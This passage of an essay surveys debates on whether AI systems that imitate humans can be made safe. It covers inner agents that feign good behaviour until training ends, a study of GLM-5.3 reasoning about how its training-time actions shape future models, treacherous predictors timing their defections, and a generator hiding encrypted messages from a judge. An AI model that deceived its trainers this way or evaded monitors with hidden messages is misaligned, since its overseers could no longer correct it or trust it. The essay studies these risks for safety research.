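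They also point out that a plan does nothing until someone carries it out. Suppose the imitator simulates a person who wants to manufacture computers and can send emails and use a bank account. The planning part takes as input the goal, the available actions and their effects. It then produces a list of emails to send and payments to make, but writing this list in the model's memory doesn't send any emails. The calculation itself would be dangerous only if the planner chose what to write in the computer's memory in order to affect the world, and the people the imitator simulates never face that problem.

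Developers often let a language model's plans take effect by giving it access to email, code and payments. If the model still writes what H would write, its plans are only as dangerous as H's. So for such systems the second answer matters less, and much depends on the first, that the planning stays human.

Cohen and Hutter adapt the third argument, which is about deception, from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others. In it, an inner agent understands that training will change it if it imitates badly, so it imitates well until training is over and then pursues its own goal. During training it makes the same predictions as an honest imitator, so the two can't be told apart by their log loss.

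Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent would need to believe that it will still exist after the next training update, and that a later version of the network will be "it". Nothing in its task encourages these beliefs, since an inner agent can help the network predict one answer without them, and even without any idea what it is.

They also doubt that the agent could survive training. Because the network's answers are right, another part of it must calculate what H would do. The agent's only visible job during training is to approve that part's output every time. This job is trivial, they argue, so training should replace the agent with something simpler or put its share of the network to better use. The agent could not prevent this by choosing its outputs carefully, because it can only approve the answer or interfere with it, and those two options give it no control over an update that changes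 a huge number of parameters at once. They don't regard this argument as conclusive. It is weaker if the same machinery both pursues the agent's goal and works out what H would do, because training would then have no idle part to remove.

The examples in the 2019 paper came from reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter criticise people who apply its conclusions to imitation without further argument. Their rebuttal, in turn, does not apply to a model trained on reward. The decisions of an agent inside such a model determine both the model's behaviour and its reward, so training favours keeping the agent.

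They deal with the other three arguments more briefly:

- **The Cartesian demon.** In 2016 Christiano imagined a predictor that takes seriously the idea that distant intelligent beings are producing its data, and will slip in a harmful error at a well-chosen moment. Cohen and Hutter say a simpler hypothesis would explain the same data without the beings.
- **The simplicity of optimality.** This is Krueger's worry in their wording, and they answer that a model would need a strangely cumbersome theory of its data to treat most actions as human and a few as perfectly planned.
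- **The character's destiny.** Gwern Branwen told a story in which a model comes to believe that it is the superintelligence in a piece of fiction, and they answer that human authors can't write a plan that would really take over the world.

### Hubinger's safe imitators

Cohen and Hutter think an inner agent would naturally ignore the outside world, while Hubinger thinks developers should deliberately look for one that does. In the 2021 discussion about copies of Bob, Hubinger said that most agents trying to imitate a safe person would not be safe, because they would pursue other things that help them imitate. For example, an agent that wants to imitate accurately has a reason to acquire more computers. But he claimed that some fairly simple kinds of agent avoid this, and simplicity matters because training is more likely to find simple solutions than complicated ones.

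The agent Hubinger described has an objective that concerns its own outputs and not the state of the world. More computers might help it calculate a better output, but getting them doesn't count as an output, so it doesn't try. This requires a firm boundary between the agent and everything else, by which he meant that the agent keeps the same idea of what its actions are no matter what true facts it learns. Even then, the agent might coordinate with other agents because they reason as it does, or build successors to do what it can't. He proposed to prevent the coordination by choosing a way of making decisions that ignores this similarity, and to prevent the building of successors by drawing the boundary so that other agents fall outside it.

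Yudkowsky replied that he was confused "from several directions". He asked whether Hubinger was imagining something like an old chess program with a known objective, when modern machine learning provides only a loss function. Hubinger said no, he was describing the kind of model that developers should aim for, and how to train it was a separate question.

Hubinger therefore claims that safe imitators exist and are simple, but this doesn't mean that ordinary training will find one. He had already said that a model which merely behaves like Bob probably has some other objective. Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic about what training produces, though neither side had looked inside a trained network to check.

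### Characters inside language models

Christiano offered some behavioural evidence, writing in 2022 that existing language models strongly appear to optimize because they imitate people who do. Such a model is much more likely to produce a good plan when it continues a human planner's work than when it is given a text it could predict only by solving a hard problem. Yudkowsky's list of primes is a text of the second kind, and nobody gets a language model to factor numbers that way. Christiano counted every stronger model that still behaved like this as weak evidence that the change would come later than Yudkowsky thought, and he invited Yudkowsky to make testable predictions.

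In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns from human text to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. If they are right, an AI assistant's planning is mostly that of a character, which is close to what Christiano had in mind.

Part of their evidence comes from "features", patterns of activity in a network that correspond to particular concepts. Models largely keep the features they learned from human text when they become assistants, and they use the same ones for the Assistant as for people in stories. In one experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to behave badly in one narrow area, and it became malicious in general. They traced much of the change to a feature that also responds to quotes from morally questionable characters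 in ordinary text. Strengthening or weakening the feature made the model more or less malicious. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* similarly describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits, and Marks and colleagues list tendencies to flatter and to make things up among the traits researchers have located.

These findings count against item 33 of "AGI Ruin", where Yudkowsky writes that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use. But Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from human text may be the easiest to recognise. A process that developed from scratch during training might be in the part of the network that nobody can interpret yet.

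A character's aims can also be bad. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly puts security holes in a program is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant resemble such a person. In iterated amplification, a copy of H could therefore become malign without containing an inner agent, if training on H's answers brought out the wrong character.

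The remaining question is whether an agent with its own aims is playing the character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the model is a "shoggoth" (named after a monster from horror fiction), an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and might take it off. This is Yudkowsky's actress without a human mind. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims itself.

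An intermediate case is a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice and lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives the user although no character in it is lying, so an inspector who looked only for dishonest characters would miss the deception.

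When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, as a model never trained as an assistant might. They see this as evidence against a "strong shoggoth", an agent with its own goals behind the assistant persona, because such an agent should show some sign of its goals outside conversations too.

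The other observation is harder to explain as pure prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then ask an easy question about dice if it lands heads or request a plan to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same pattern appeared across 50 versions with different tasks and the sides of the coin swapped. The base model for Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained only to predict text, usually gave each side a probability of about 50%.

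If the coin is fair, a predictor that splits its probability evenly between heads and tails has a log loss of 1 bit, while one that favours heads by 88 to 1 has an average loss of about 3.2 bits. Training as an assistant has made the model worse at predicting and biased its predictions toward what the Assistant prefers. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model may have adopted the Assistant's preferences, that it may expect stories about the Assistant to turn out well, or that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters. They don't think the evidence decides between these explanations. It does show that one character's preferences can affect text meant to come from someone else, which is undesirable in a copy of H.

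### What reward adds

Developers train Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its competitors on reward after they have learned to predict text, so these models are not pure imitators. Marks and colleagues point out that programs such as AlphaZero learn to pursue a goal from reward without human examples, so their agency can't belong to a character they are imitating. The researchers expect more reward training to give language models more opportunities to develop agency of this kind. It is unclear how much this has happened so far. Language models have struggled to learn new codes that are rare in the text they first learned from, which suggests that later training mostly brings out existing abilities, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to have acquired new ones. Marks and colleagues did not find that their account predicted behaviour less well during 2025, when developers greatly increased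 reward training.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) bears on the argument about deception. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. While reading the written reasoning of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai on standard tests, they noticed that it occasionally considered how its actions might affect future models through training. For example, it reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be and took this into account when deciding how to act. The tests did not mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to provoke such thoughts.

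GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. This reasoning requires believing that the model will last beyond the next update and that its outputs will change what it becomes. Cohen and Hutter said an imitator would have no reason to form these beliefs.

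The finding doesn't refute them, because GLM-5.3 is not an imitator in their sense. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai produced it by scaling up the previous model's fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, over a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. After reading many transcripts, Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning developed during reinforcement learning from the model's habit of thinking about how it would be scored. OpenAI saw a similar habit in one of its models. By the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, that model's reasoning about its tests had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

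It is also unclear whether the reasoning comes from an inner agent or from a character the model is playing. A model that has read about how companies train AI could be playing an AI that knows these facts and reasons from them. The distinction would matter little to a developer whose model had protected a bad goal this way. The researchers could see this reasoning only because the model wrote it down, which an agent hiding its aims might not do.

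Training on reward weakens both sides' inferences about imitators, but it weakens Cohen and Hutter's most. It replaces a training target that a takeover would violate with a score that a takeover might improve, and it pushes training to remove the human laziness that kept the simulated planner harmless. Training also no longer compares Krueger's unlimited planner with what people did, so the evidence that ruled it out in Cohen's reply stops accumulating. Christiano's observation about the language models of 2022 remains true of those models, but it is weaker evidence about successors that learned to plan by succeeding. Hubinger's imitator is safe because its goals concern only its own outputs, and rewarding a model for results in the world teaches it goals that extend beyond those outputs.

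Yudkowsky and Kosoy both explain how an agent might arise in a system trained only to predict. Their arguments become less necessary when developers also train with reward, which is a more direct way to produce an agent. A reader reviewing *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in 2024 said that the abilities of a model trained only on human text had become an academic question, because developers were adding so many other kinds of training.

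Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also distinguishes imitation from reinforcement learning in posts from 2025 and 2026. In his view, learning from text turns what people wrote directly into what the model writes, so a model can pick up decent human habits along with human skills. He doesn't expect those habits in an AI that gets its abilities from reward. He thinks an AI that can keep learning for years, as people do, probably won't rely on imitation at all.

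Developers can use imitation alone for the distillation step of iterated amplification. To keep the protection that Cohen and Hutter describe, they would have to start with a model trained only to predict text, then train it on the team's answers without scoring any answers. If they started with a finished assistant such as GLM-5.3, the copy of H would inherit any aims the assistant had already learned from reward.

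## Whether checks against real humans can guarantee a faithful imitator

Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to learn exact copies of people would have to be superintelligent. In 2018 he argued that this makes iterated amplification circular, because developers must trust that AI before the scheme has given them any reason to. If some other method could align it, they wouldn't need the scheme.

The alternative is to get faithful imitations of humans from an AI that developers don't trust. Yudkowsky thought this would require very strict confinement. For example, developers could not let an untrusted superintelligence make up questions for people to learn how they behave. It would have to learn from examples it had no part in choosing, so whether this approach works depends heavily on how many examples it needs.

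### A million predictors

Yudkowsky recalled one proposal from his conversations with Christiano. Developers would train a million predictors, varied enough that at least one has the sole aim of predicting people faithfully. When the predictions diverge, the developers would have a real person do the task and drop the predictors that were wrong. A bad predictor might behave well for years, but its first harmful answer would have to differ from the faithful predictor's, and the developers could then pause the system and check.

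Running a million predictors also takes a million times as much compute as running one, which both men considered unacceptable. Christiano knew of possible ways to reduce the compute needed, such as representing the predictors implicitly.

Yudkowsky then estimated how much human work the checks would take. Suppose an amplified team does the equivalent of sending a quadrillion messages, and corrupting a billion of them is enough to corrupt its output. A bad predictor then has to move only one millionth of its probability from the messages people really send to harmful ones. Each time developers compare it with a message from a real person, it has given that message slightly less probability than an honest predictor did. Its odds fall by one part in a million, so after n samples they have shrunk by a factor of

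(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

Each sample is a person thinking for a day. Yudkowsky thought that finding even 100 people trustworthy enough for the work would be a lot to ask, and 100 people working every day would need this long:

| Human samples | Odds against the bad predictor | Time for 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.7 to 1 | 27 years |
| 7 million | about 1,100 to 1 | 192 years |
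| 14 million | about 1.2 million to 1 | 383 years |

Odds of 1,100 to 1 aren't enough because some bad predictors will be lucky. If these predictors also bet on details as unpredictable as coin flips, about a thousand in a million can get 1,000 times ahead by chance. The developers need another factor of 1,000 to overcome this, which brings the total to 14 million. Yudkowsky suspected, but wasn't sure, that the developers would need that many for each bad predictor they wanted to remove.

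Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, however rarely that predictor would cheat. He called the problem mathematically tricky but not frightening compared with the others he faced. He had become pessimistic about large ensembles anyway, partly because a million predictors would probably be too few.

Yudkowsky saw a larger problem in applying the method to imperfect copies, which the two copies compared earlier illustrate. After 100 human samples, the odds against the harmless copy with typing errors are about 38,000 to 1, while the odds for the copy with rare harmful answers have barely changed. A test of fidelity therefore rejects the harmless copy before the harmful one, unless developers can specify which differences to ignore. Christiano thought they could probably solve this problem too.

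### Choosing which answers to check

The estimate of 14 million assumes that developers check messages without knowing where a bad predictor will cheat. Christiano's *Active learning for opaque predictors* explains why a few well-chosen checks could be as effective. Suppose a predictor gives equal weight to an honest model of its surroundings and to a hostile hypothesis that differs only in a few strategically chosen situations. The first human answer in one of those situations rules out the hostile hypothesis.

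It is hard to catch a bad prediction in time. Christiano imagined a system that answers 100,000 questions a day, of which a human has time to answer one. A day is bad if even one prediction is unacceptable. Suppose the predictor's total log loss will never be more than 10 bits worse than that of some good enough predictor. If the human answers a random question each day, there can be a million bad days, which is more than 2,700 years. If the developers can see the separate hypotheses, and good ones hold at least a thousandth of the weight, they can ask the human the question on which the hypotheses disagree most each day and have at most 1,000 bad days. But nobody knows how to do this with an opaque predictor, which doesn't show its hypotheses separately.

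Amplification makes the search harder, because one answer may depend on an enormous tree of sub-questions. The solution proposed in the discussion under *a scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* is to trace disagreements down the tree. If two predictors disagree about which transit design is better, developers check whether the predictors also disagree about how H would split the question. If not, developers compare the predictors' answers to the sub-questions, and continue down until they reach a disagreement a person can settle. This finds only the disagreements that affect the final answer, and the questions along the way must be safe to ask.

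A bad predictor could also disagree on purpose about a bizarre question to make developers ask the human that question, with harmful results. The scheme therefore takes questions in the order they arrive, and asks the human only when predictors with good records disagree about the current one. This prevents a bad predictor from making up a question, though it can still wait for a convenient one. The scheme thus partly meets Yudkowsky's condition that an untrusted AI must not write the questions.

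### Training against a judge

Developers could instead train the imitator to fool a judge, as in the guessing game that Christiano adapted for Hugh and Arthur. One strength of the ordinary version of this training, described in Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, is that it can show developers that the imitator is a poor copy. If people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they receive and the imitator can't, the judge can catch the imitator by checking the grid.

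But a judge can only penalise differences it can detect. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) points out that if the judge understands grammar but not content, the imitator learns only to write grammatical answers. Yudkowsky later argued that the judge must be at least as intelligent as the imitator, and that developers must also be able to trust it, because a judge with other aims could let harmful answers through. He knew of no easier way to find a trustworthy superintelligent judge than to find a trustworthy superintelligent imitator, so relying on a judge is still circular.

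Even a more intelligent judge can miss some differences. Taylor and colleagues imagine one system that generates pictures of cats and another that checks them for hidden messages. The lowest-order bits of each picture should be random, but the first system can replace them with a message encrypted for an outsider. The judge can't distinguish the encrypted message from random bits, however intelligent it is, because it doesn't have the outsider's private key.

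Scoring the imitator by log loss, which Arbital calls retrodiction, avoids this problem. Hidden messages can only worsen the imitator's score, although Yudkowsky calculates that the penalty can be small.

Retrodiction has two weaknesses of its own. First, nobody has shown that a machine that can efficiently imitate a person can also efficiently produce a model that provably gives the person's answers a high probability. Second, it is hard to tell whether a score is good in absolute terms. A loss of 40 bits on a Sudoku grid could mean either that the imitator can't solve Sudoku or that people fill in grids unpredictably.

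Taylor and colleagues considered variational autoencoders a particularly promising way to train imitators. These networks learn to generate data like their training examples, but they can efficiently imitate a person only by using "reversible" algorithms, which is a fairly strict limit. This limit matters for the prime numbers in Yudkowsky's list, for example, because they are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product.

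They also warned that a carelessly defined objective could reward harmful ways of finding out what a person would do, such as operating on the person's brain. They thought imitating an engineer on a complex task might require a detailed psychological model, which could be much harder to learn than engineering. They did not determine what statistical guarantee an imitator could have.

### Acting only where the plausible models agree

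The KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") framework offers one kind of guarantee. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that fits its data and answers only when they all agree. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained only on pictures of Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud. These pictures don't show whether the user wants to sort by tank or by brightness. The two hypotheses disagree on a bright picture of an American tank, so the classifier queries the user.

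Under certain conditions, such a learner makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions. But according to Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, this is hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors. The guarantee also requires one of the hypotheses to be right. If a variant relaxes this requirement, the number of human answers it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses.

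Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) proved a much more general result in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Most earlier guarantees for imitators assumed that the environment restarts. Theirs covers an environment that never restarts, where one mistake can change everything that follows.

The imitator starts with a list of models of the human, which may be infinite but must be countable, and gives each a starting weight. At every step it does the following:

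1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the human chose.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The designers choose α, and a smaller value keeps more models.
3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives, and acts with that probability.
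4. These minima usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the human to act.

Suppose two models remain and there are two possible actions:

| | First action | Second action | Ask the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| The imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The imitator takes each action on its own with the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it. Suppose model A is the true human and gives 0.9 to the first action, 0.1 to the second and zero to sabotage. Model B is treacherous and gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The imitator then never commits sabotage on its own, even if B has far more weight than A. It takes the first action 60% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and asks the human the remaining 30% of the time. Whenever the human then picks the first action, B's weight relative to A's falls by a third.

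This method breaks the circle in one respect, because nobody has to know which model is honest. The honest model only has to be on the list and have enough weight to stay there. If w is the starting weight of the true human, the probability that the true model always stays among those the imitator keeps is at least

1 − α/w

If α is a hundredth of w, this is 99%. The imitator also asks less and less often. If θₜ is its probability of asking at step t and there are |A| possible actions, then

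expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ s, where s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum runs over the imitator's whole life, and it could not stay finite if the imitator kept asking at a steady rate. The theorem that matters most for safety concerns events the human would be unlikely to cause. Let p be the probability of some bad event within t steps if the human acted the whole time. When the imitator runs instead, the probability that this event happens while the true model stays on the list is at most

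t²s / [ log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3)) ]³

This limit approaches zero as p does. An event the human would never cause therefore has no chance of happening unless the true model drops off the list. The theorem also assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way whoever took it.

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. There were about half a million possible models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or 1.5% of steps, and no client left.

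The formulas guarantee far less than this. The example had 17 possible actions and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models started with equal weight, s would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the guarantee would have allowed the imitator to ask at every step of every run. An s this large also makes the limit on bad events useless to developers unless p is zero or extremely small. The theorem proves that a faithful imitator of this kind exists, but it can't show that a particular imitator is faithful enough to use.

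Cohen and colleagues say a main weakness is their assumption that the true human is on the list, since any computer model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They also can't give general advice on choosing α, because the right value depends on w, which nobody knows. Demonstrations before the imitator starts work could raise w quickly if most wrong models make mistakes early.

Iterated amplification makes these checks harder in practice. After the first round, the model copies a team rather than H alone, so getting the right answer requires running the whole team.

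### How many treacherous models there are

Cohen presented the result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Christiano thought something like it might lead to aligned AI if computation were unlimited, though he suspected the tree of humans consulting humans would be misaligned. He then questioned how many human answers the imitator would need.

In the worst case, every treacherous model behaves perfectly until it defects, and each defects at a different moment, so each human answer rules out only one of them. The number of answers needed then depends on how much starting weight the treacherous models have compared with the honest one. Christiano thought that if a model's description takes a trillion bits, the honest model could easily take 100 bits more than a treacherous one. If each extra bit halves the starting weight, the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰,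 and the imitator might need about 10³⁰ answers.

Cohen expected the ratio to favour the honest model. A treacherous model has to predict what the human would do and also decide when to cheat, so he thought the part that predicts the human should be simpler on its own. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the program's own description. A short program can generate a long one and then run it, just as a short description of physics might generate a being who can predict people.

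Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when treacherous models would attack. Cohen argued that no individual model gains by spreading out the attacks. If many of them choose the same important moment, a single human answer exposes them all. Christiano thought a competent model would avoid such a moment, because the imitator would probably ask for help then, and would cheat when fewer other models were cheating. Cohen's argument works only if the models are bad at competing with the developers, so it is little reassurance if they are as capable as Yudkowsky fears.

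Kosoy sketched a simpler rule for a human who always gives the same yes-or-no answer to a question. Suppose all the malign models together have a weight of at most ε. The imitator answers "yes" only if the remaining models that predict "yes" outweigh those that predict "no" by more than ε, and it answers "no" only if the reverse holds. Otherwise it asks the human. The malign models then can't determine an answer by themselves. Christiano agreed that this settled how many questions were necessary in that setting. But the number still depends on the ratio of ε to the true model's weight, and he thought that ratio might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

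He raised two other concerns. Efficient learning methods probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so comparing many could make every answer take much more computation. And if many systems stop to ask for help at once, the pause itself could be dangerous.

Neural networks make the comparison even harder. Hubinger pointed out that networks trained in the same basic way tend to behave alike, so training several copies may not produce the disagreement that would trigger a question. Kosoy suggested starting them from different random settings or adding noise during training, but this doesn't guarantee that one of them will be honest.

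### What later work has added

*RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024), a sequel by Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, examines what happens when developers use an imitator to restrain a system trained by reward. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the probabilities its models give an action instead of taking the lowest. In a new situation, it gives some probability to actions the human would never take because it can't rule them out, and reward training can then amplify that probability.

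More data helps surprisingly little. The proof relies on a simple event that has never happened before, after which the imitator has no evidence that people will keep behaving as usual. Such events become more complicated as the data grows, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. When the researchers trained the language model Mixtral with reinforcement learning, it exploited its base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They called the result bad but not catastrophic.

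The imitator that asks for help would avoid this in theory. If any model it considers plausible rules out an action, the imitator gives that action no probability, so reward training cannot amplify it. But an exact version needs too much computation to run, and the researchers had no adequate approximation to test.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies a related problem, in which a learner must assess the properties of an opaque model with help from two competing AI or human "provers", only one of which is honest. Like the ensemble proposal, this approach assumes that at least one participant is honest, so the learner doesn't need to know which one to trust.

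In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved that a learner can approach a mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even when some errors are permanent and no situation ever repeats exactly. They measure success by reward, so the learner has to do about as well as the mentor but need not copy the mentor faithfully. The learner asks for help in situations unlike any it has seen, and they assume that what it learned in one situation carries over to similar ones.

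The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the upper limit on the learner's total shortfall grows roughly as the number of steps raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Halving the limit on the average shortfall per step then takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 million times as many when n is 10.

Language is difficult for this approach because two instructions can differ only by the word "not" and call for opposite actions. A learner that treated them as similar would carry on without asking. Developers would therefore need a measure of similarity based on meaning, and if that measure came from a trained model, they would have to trust that model as well.

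## Whether dangerous AI arrives before faithful copies of humans

Checking an imitator against real people takes time, and competitors may not wait. Yudkowsky's 2018 objections were partly about this. If an AI must be more powerful to copy a person faithfully than to be dangerous, somebody will be able to build a dangerous AI first. Iterated amplification would then come too late, even if everything else about it worked.

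Copies that arrive in time also have to run fast enough to be used. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would be nearly fatal to the scheme, because other developers would choose something faster.

### A smaller target

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued with Michael Cohen in 2019 about whether dangerous AI would arrive before faithful copies of humans. Cohen had suggested that a careful team might use imitations of people to stop others from building dangerous AI. He imagined training them on households whose members took turns doing tasks at a computer.

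Dai thought a safe copy of a person would be harder to build than an AI of human-level intelligence, because few of the many possible systems that count as intelligent would resemble a person closely enough to be safe. He also thought training a copy would require more specific and expensive data. He was less sure that a copy would cost more to run once built.

Cohen thought that imitating people and pursuing goals in the world were about equally hard for an AI. A goal-pursuing AI has to model the world, including the people in it. An imitator has to model a few people, but that requires modelling what they know about the world. The goal-pursuing AI must also spend time planning.

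Dai replied that developers would probably use a crude search, such as neural network training, to find a much cleverer learner, which could then work out what people are like from little data. A copy would have to come directly from the crude search, which would need far more data. Cohen thought Dai was comparing a learner that had not yet studied anything with one that had already studied people. In Cohen's view, if a crude search can find a clever general learner, it can also find a clever predictor, which could then learn about people just as efficiently.

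Dai also argued that a copy must spend effort on details that don't matter. Suppose H tends to prefer the second of two transit designs when tired. An AI whose only goal is to build a good tunnel can ignore this habit, but a copy of H has to reproduce it. Dai mentioned biases that come from human physiology and images that happen to trigger a memory. Nobody knows which of these details a copy can safely leave out, so it has to learn them all.

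Cohen answered that a copy needs to model people only in the situations they will face. If H only answers transit questions, the copy never has to work out how H would run a spy network. A planner, by contrast, has to consider how people would react to each plan it might try, including those it rejects. Cohen also expected an imperfect copy to get quirks wrong before anything important, and he thought such errors were harmless.

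Cohen agreed with Dai about some tasks. Reinforcement learning masters chess with far less data and intelligence than it would take to model a person, and driving requires only a coarse model of people, except in rare situations. But Cohen thought that an AI trying to take over the world would have to understand how people reason strategically, what would make them suspicious, and how to fool them. Such an AI and one that imitates humans would then both have to model "the smart part of the human", and he suggested that this might be the crux of their disagreement.

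Dai granted this for the sake of argument, though he still thought an AI might find a way to kill everyone without understanding people very well. He added that a safe copy would also need an accurate model of human values, while a dangerous AI would only need to know that people have different values from its own and would therefore resist. Cohen didn't think moderate errors about values would be disastrous, because a copy slightly wrong about what people want would still be far from indifferent to human life.

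Dai also pointed out that AI systems trained by reward had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators had. Cohen thought those games gave reinforcement learning an unusual advantage, because the system can assume that the other players will behave roughly as it does and doesn't have to learn a separate model of them. It would lose this advantage against people in the outside world.

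### How large a lead the careful team needs

Cohen compared a careful team building copies of people with a reckless team building a goal-pursuing AI. The careful team needs h, the amount of training an AI needs to predict people well. The reckless team needs h + d, where d is the additional training an AI needs to take over the world. With equal computing power, the careful team finishes first. If the careful team has f times as much computing power, the reckless team takes at least f times as long.

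Dai's view amounts to replacing h with a smaller amount, r, for the reckless team, because it needs only a rough model of people. The careful team then finishes first only if

h / f < r + d

If h is 100, r is 20 and d is 5, the careful team needs more than four times as much computing power as the reckless one. If its method is also ten times slower, it needs more than forty times as much.

Even if faithful copies arrived first, they might not be able to prevent dangerous AI. They would have only ordinary human abilities, so they would have to rely on their numbers. Cohen was fairly sure that seven billion copies could do it, with one to monitor each person on Earth, and he thought that 1,000 might be enough. By his naive estimate, a team with f times its rival's computing power could be running about f copies by the time the rival succeeded. It could run many more if, as he expected, running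 a model takes much less computing power than training it.

Dai noted that the reckless team could also grow. It could put an early version of its AI to work on jobs that don't require modelling people, then spend the earnings on more computers. Cohen called this a good point.

### Beating chess players and copying them

Chess is a useful test of which comes first, because programs that try to win and programs that try to copy a person face the same positions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997. Work on copying people with modern neural networks came much later. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, which adapts AlphaZero's design to predict the move a person made instead of choosing the best one. The researchers trained a separate model for each band of player ratings. Searching through possible continuations is crucial to AlphaZero's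 strength, but it made Maia's predictions worse, so Maia does not search.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, combined the separate models into one that takes both players' skill into account. They compared it with Maia and with two engines built to win, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. The table shows how often each program chose the move that a person had actually played in an online game:

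| Program | Built to | Skilled players | Advanced players | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, strongest setting tested | win | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | win | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia, trained on mid-level players | copy | 50.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| Maia-2 | copy | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

The engines matched masters' moves more often than weaker players' moves because masters are likelier to find the best move. Although the engines could beat all of these players, they chose a different move more than half the time.

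The best copier of human chess moves so far is Maia-3. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained it on fast online games played between January 2023 and July 2025. They tested it on 884,049 positions from 2022, excluding opening moves, which are easy to memorize, and moves made with little time left. Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of the moves. The original Maia scored 51.6% on the same test, and the previous record was 55.9%.

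Monroe and colleagues also trained a version of the same network design on games that Leela had played against itself. This version raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several tournaments. It has 191 million parameters, compared with 79 million for the model that copies chess players. So copying chess players moderately well doesn't require a larger network than beating them. But Yudkowsky's claim was about copying them exactly, and it's hard to tell what a score of 57.1% implies about that.

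### Why a perfect copy would not score 100%

Tang and colleagues point out that the highest possible score is far below 100%, because even one player does not always make the same move in the same position. Suppose a player facing a certain position moves the knight 60% of the time, the bishop 30% and a pawn 10%. A program that always predicts the knight will be right 60% of the time, and no program can do better. A perfect copy would choose among the three moves as the player does, so its choice would match the player's only 46% of the time:

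0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

The program with the higher score is therefore the worse copy, since it never moves the bishop or the pawn. Match rates in general have this weakness, because they reward only the single best guess.

The ceiling is also hard to measure, because researchers would need to see the same person in the same position many times, and after the opening this almost never happens. In one large collection of games, only 0.02% of the positions that players reached after 15 moves by each side had appeared in those players' earlier games. Maia-3 may be closer to a perfect copy than its score of 57.1% suggests, but we can't tell how close from the score alone.

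### Copying one player

Iterated amplification copies particular people, whom its designers have chosen because they trust them. The collection just mentioned comes from McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, who adapted Maia to 400 individual players. They trained each model on 80% of one player's games and tested it on games it had not seen. How much this helped depended on how many games the player had played:

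| Games by the player | Best general Maia | Model of that player |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
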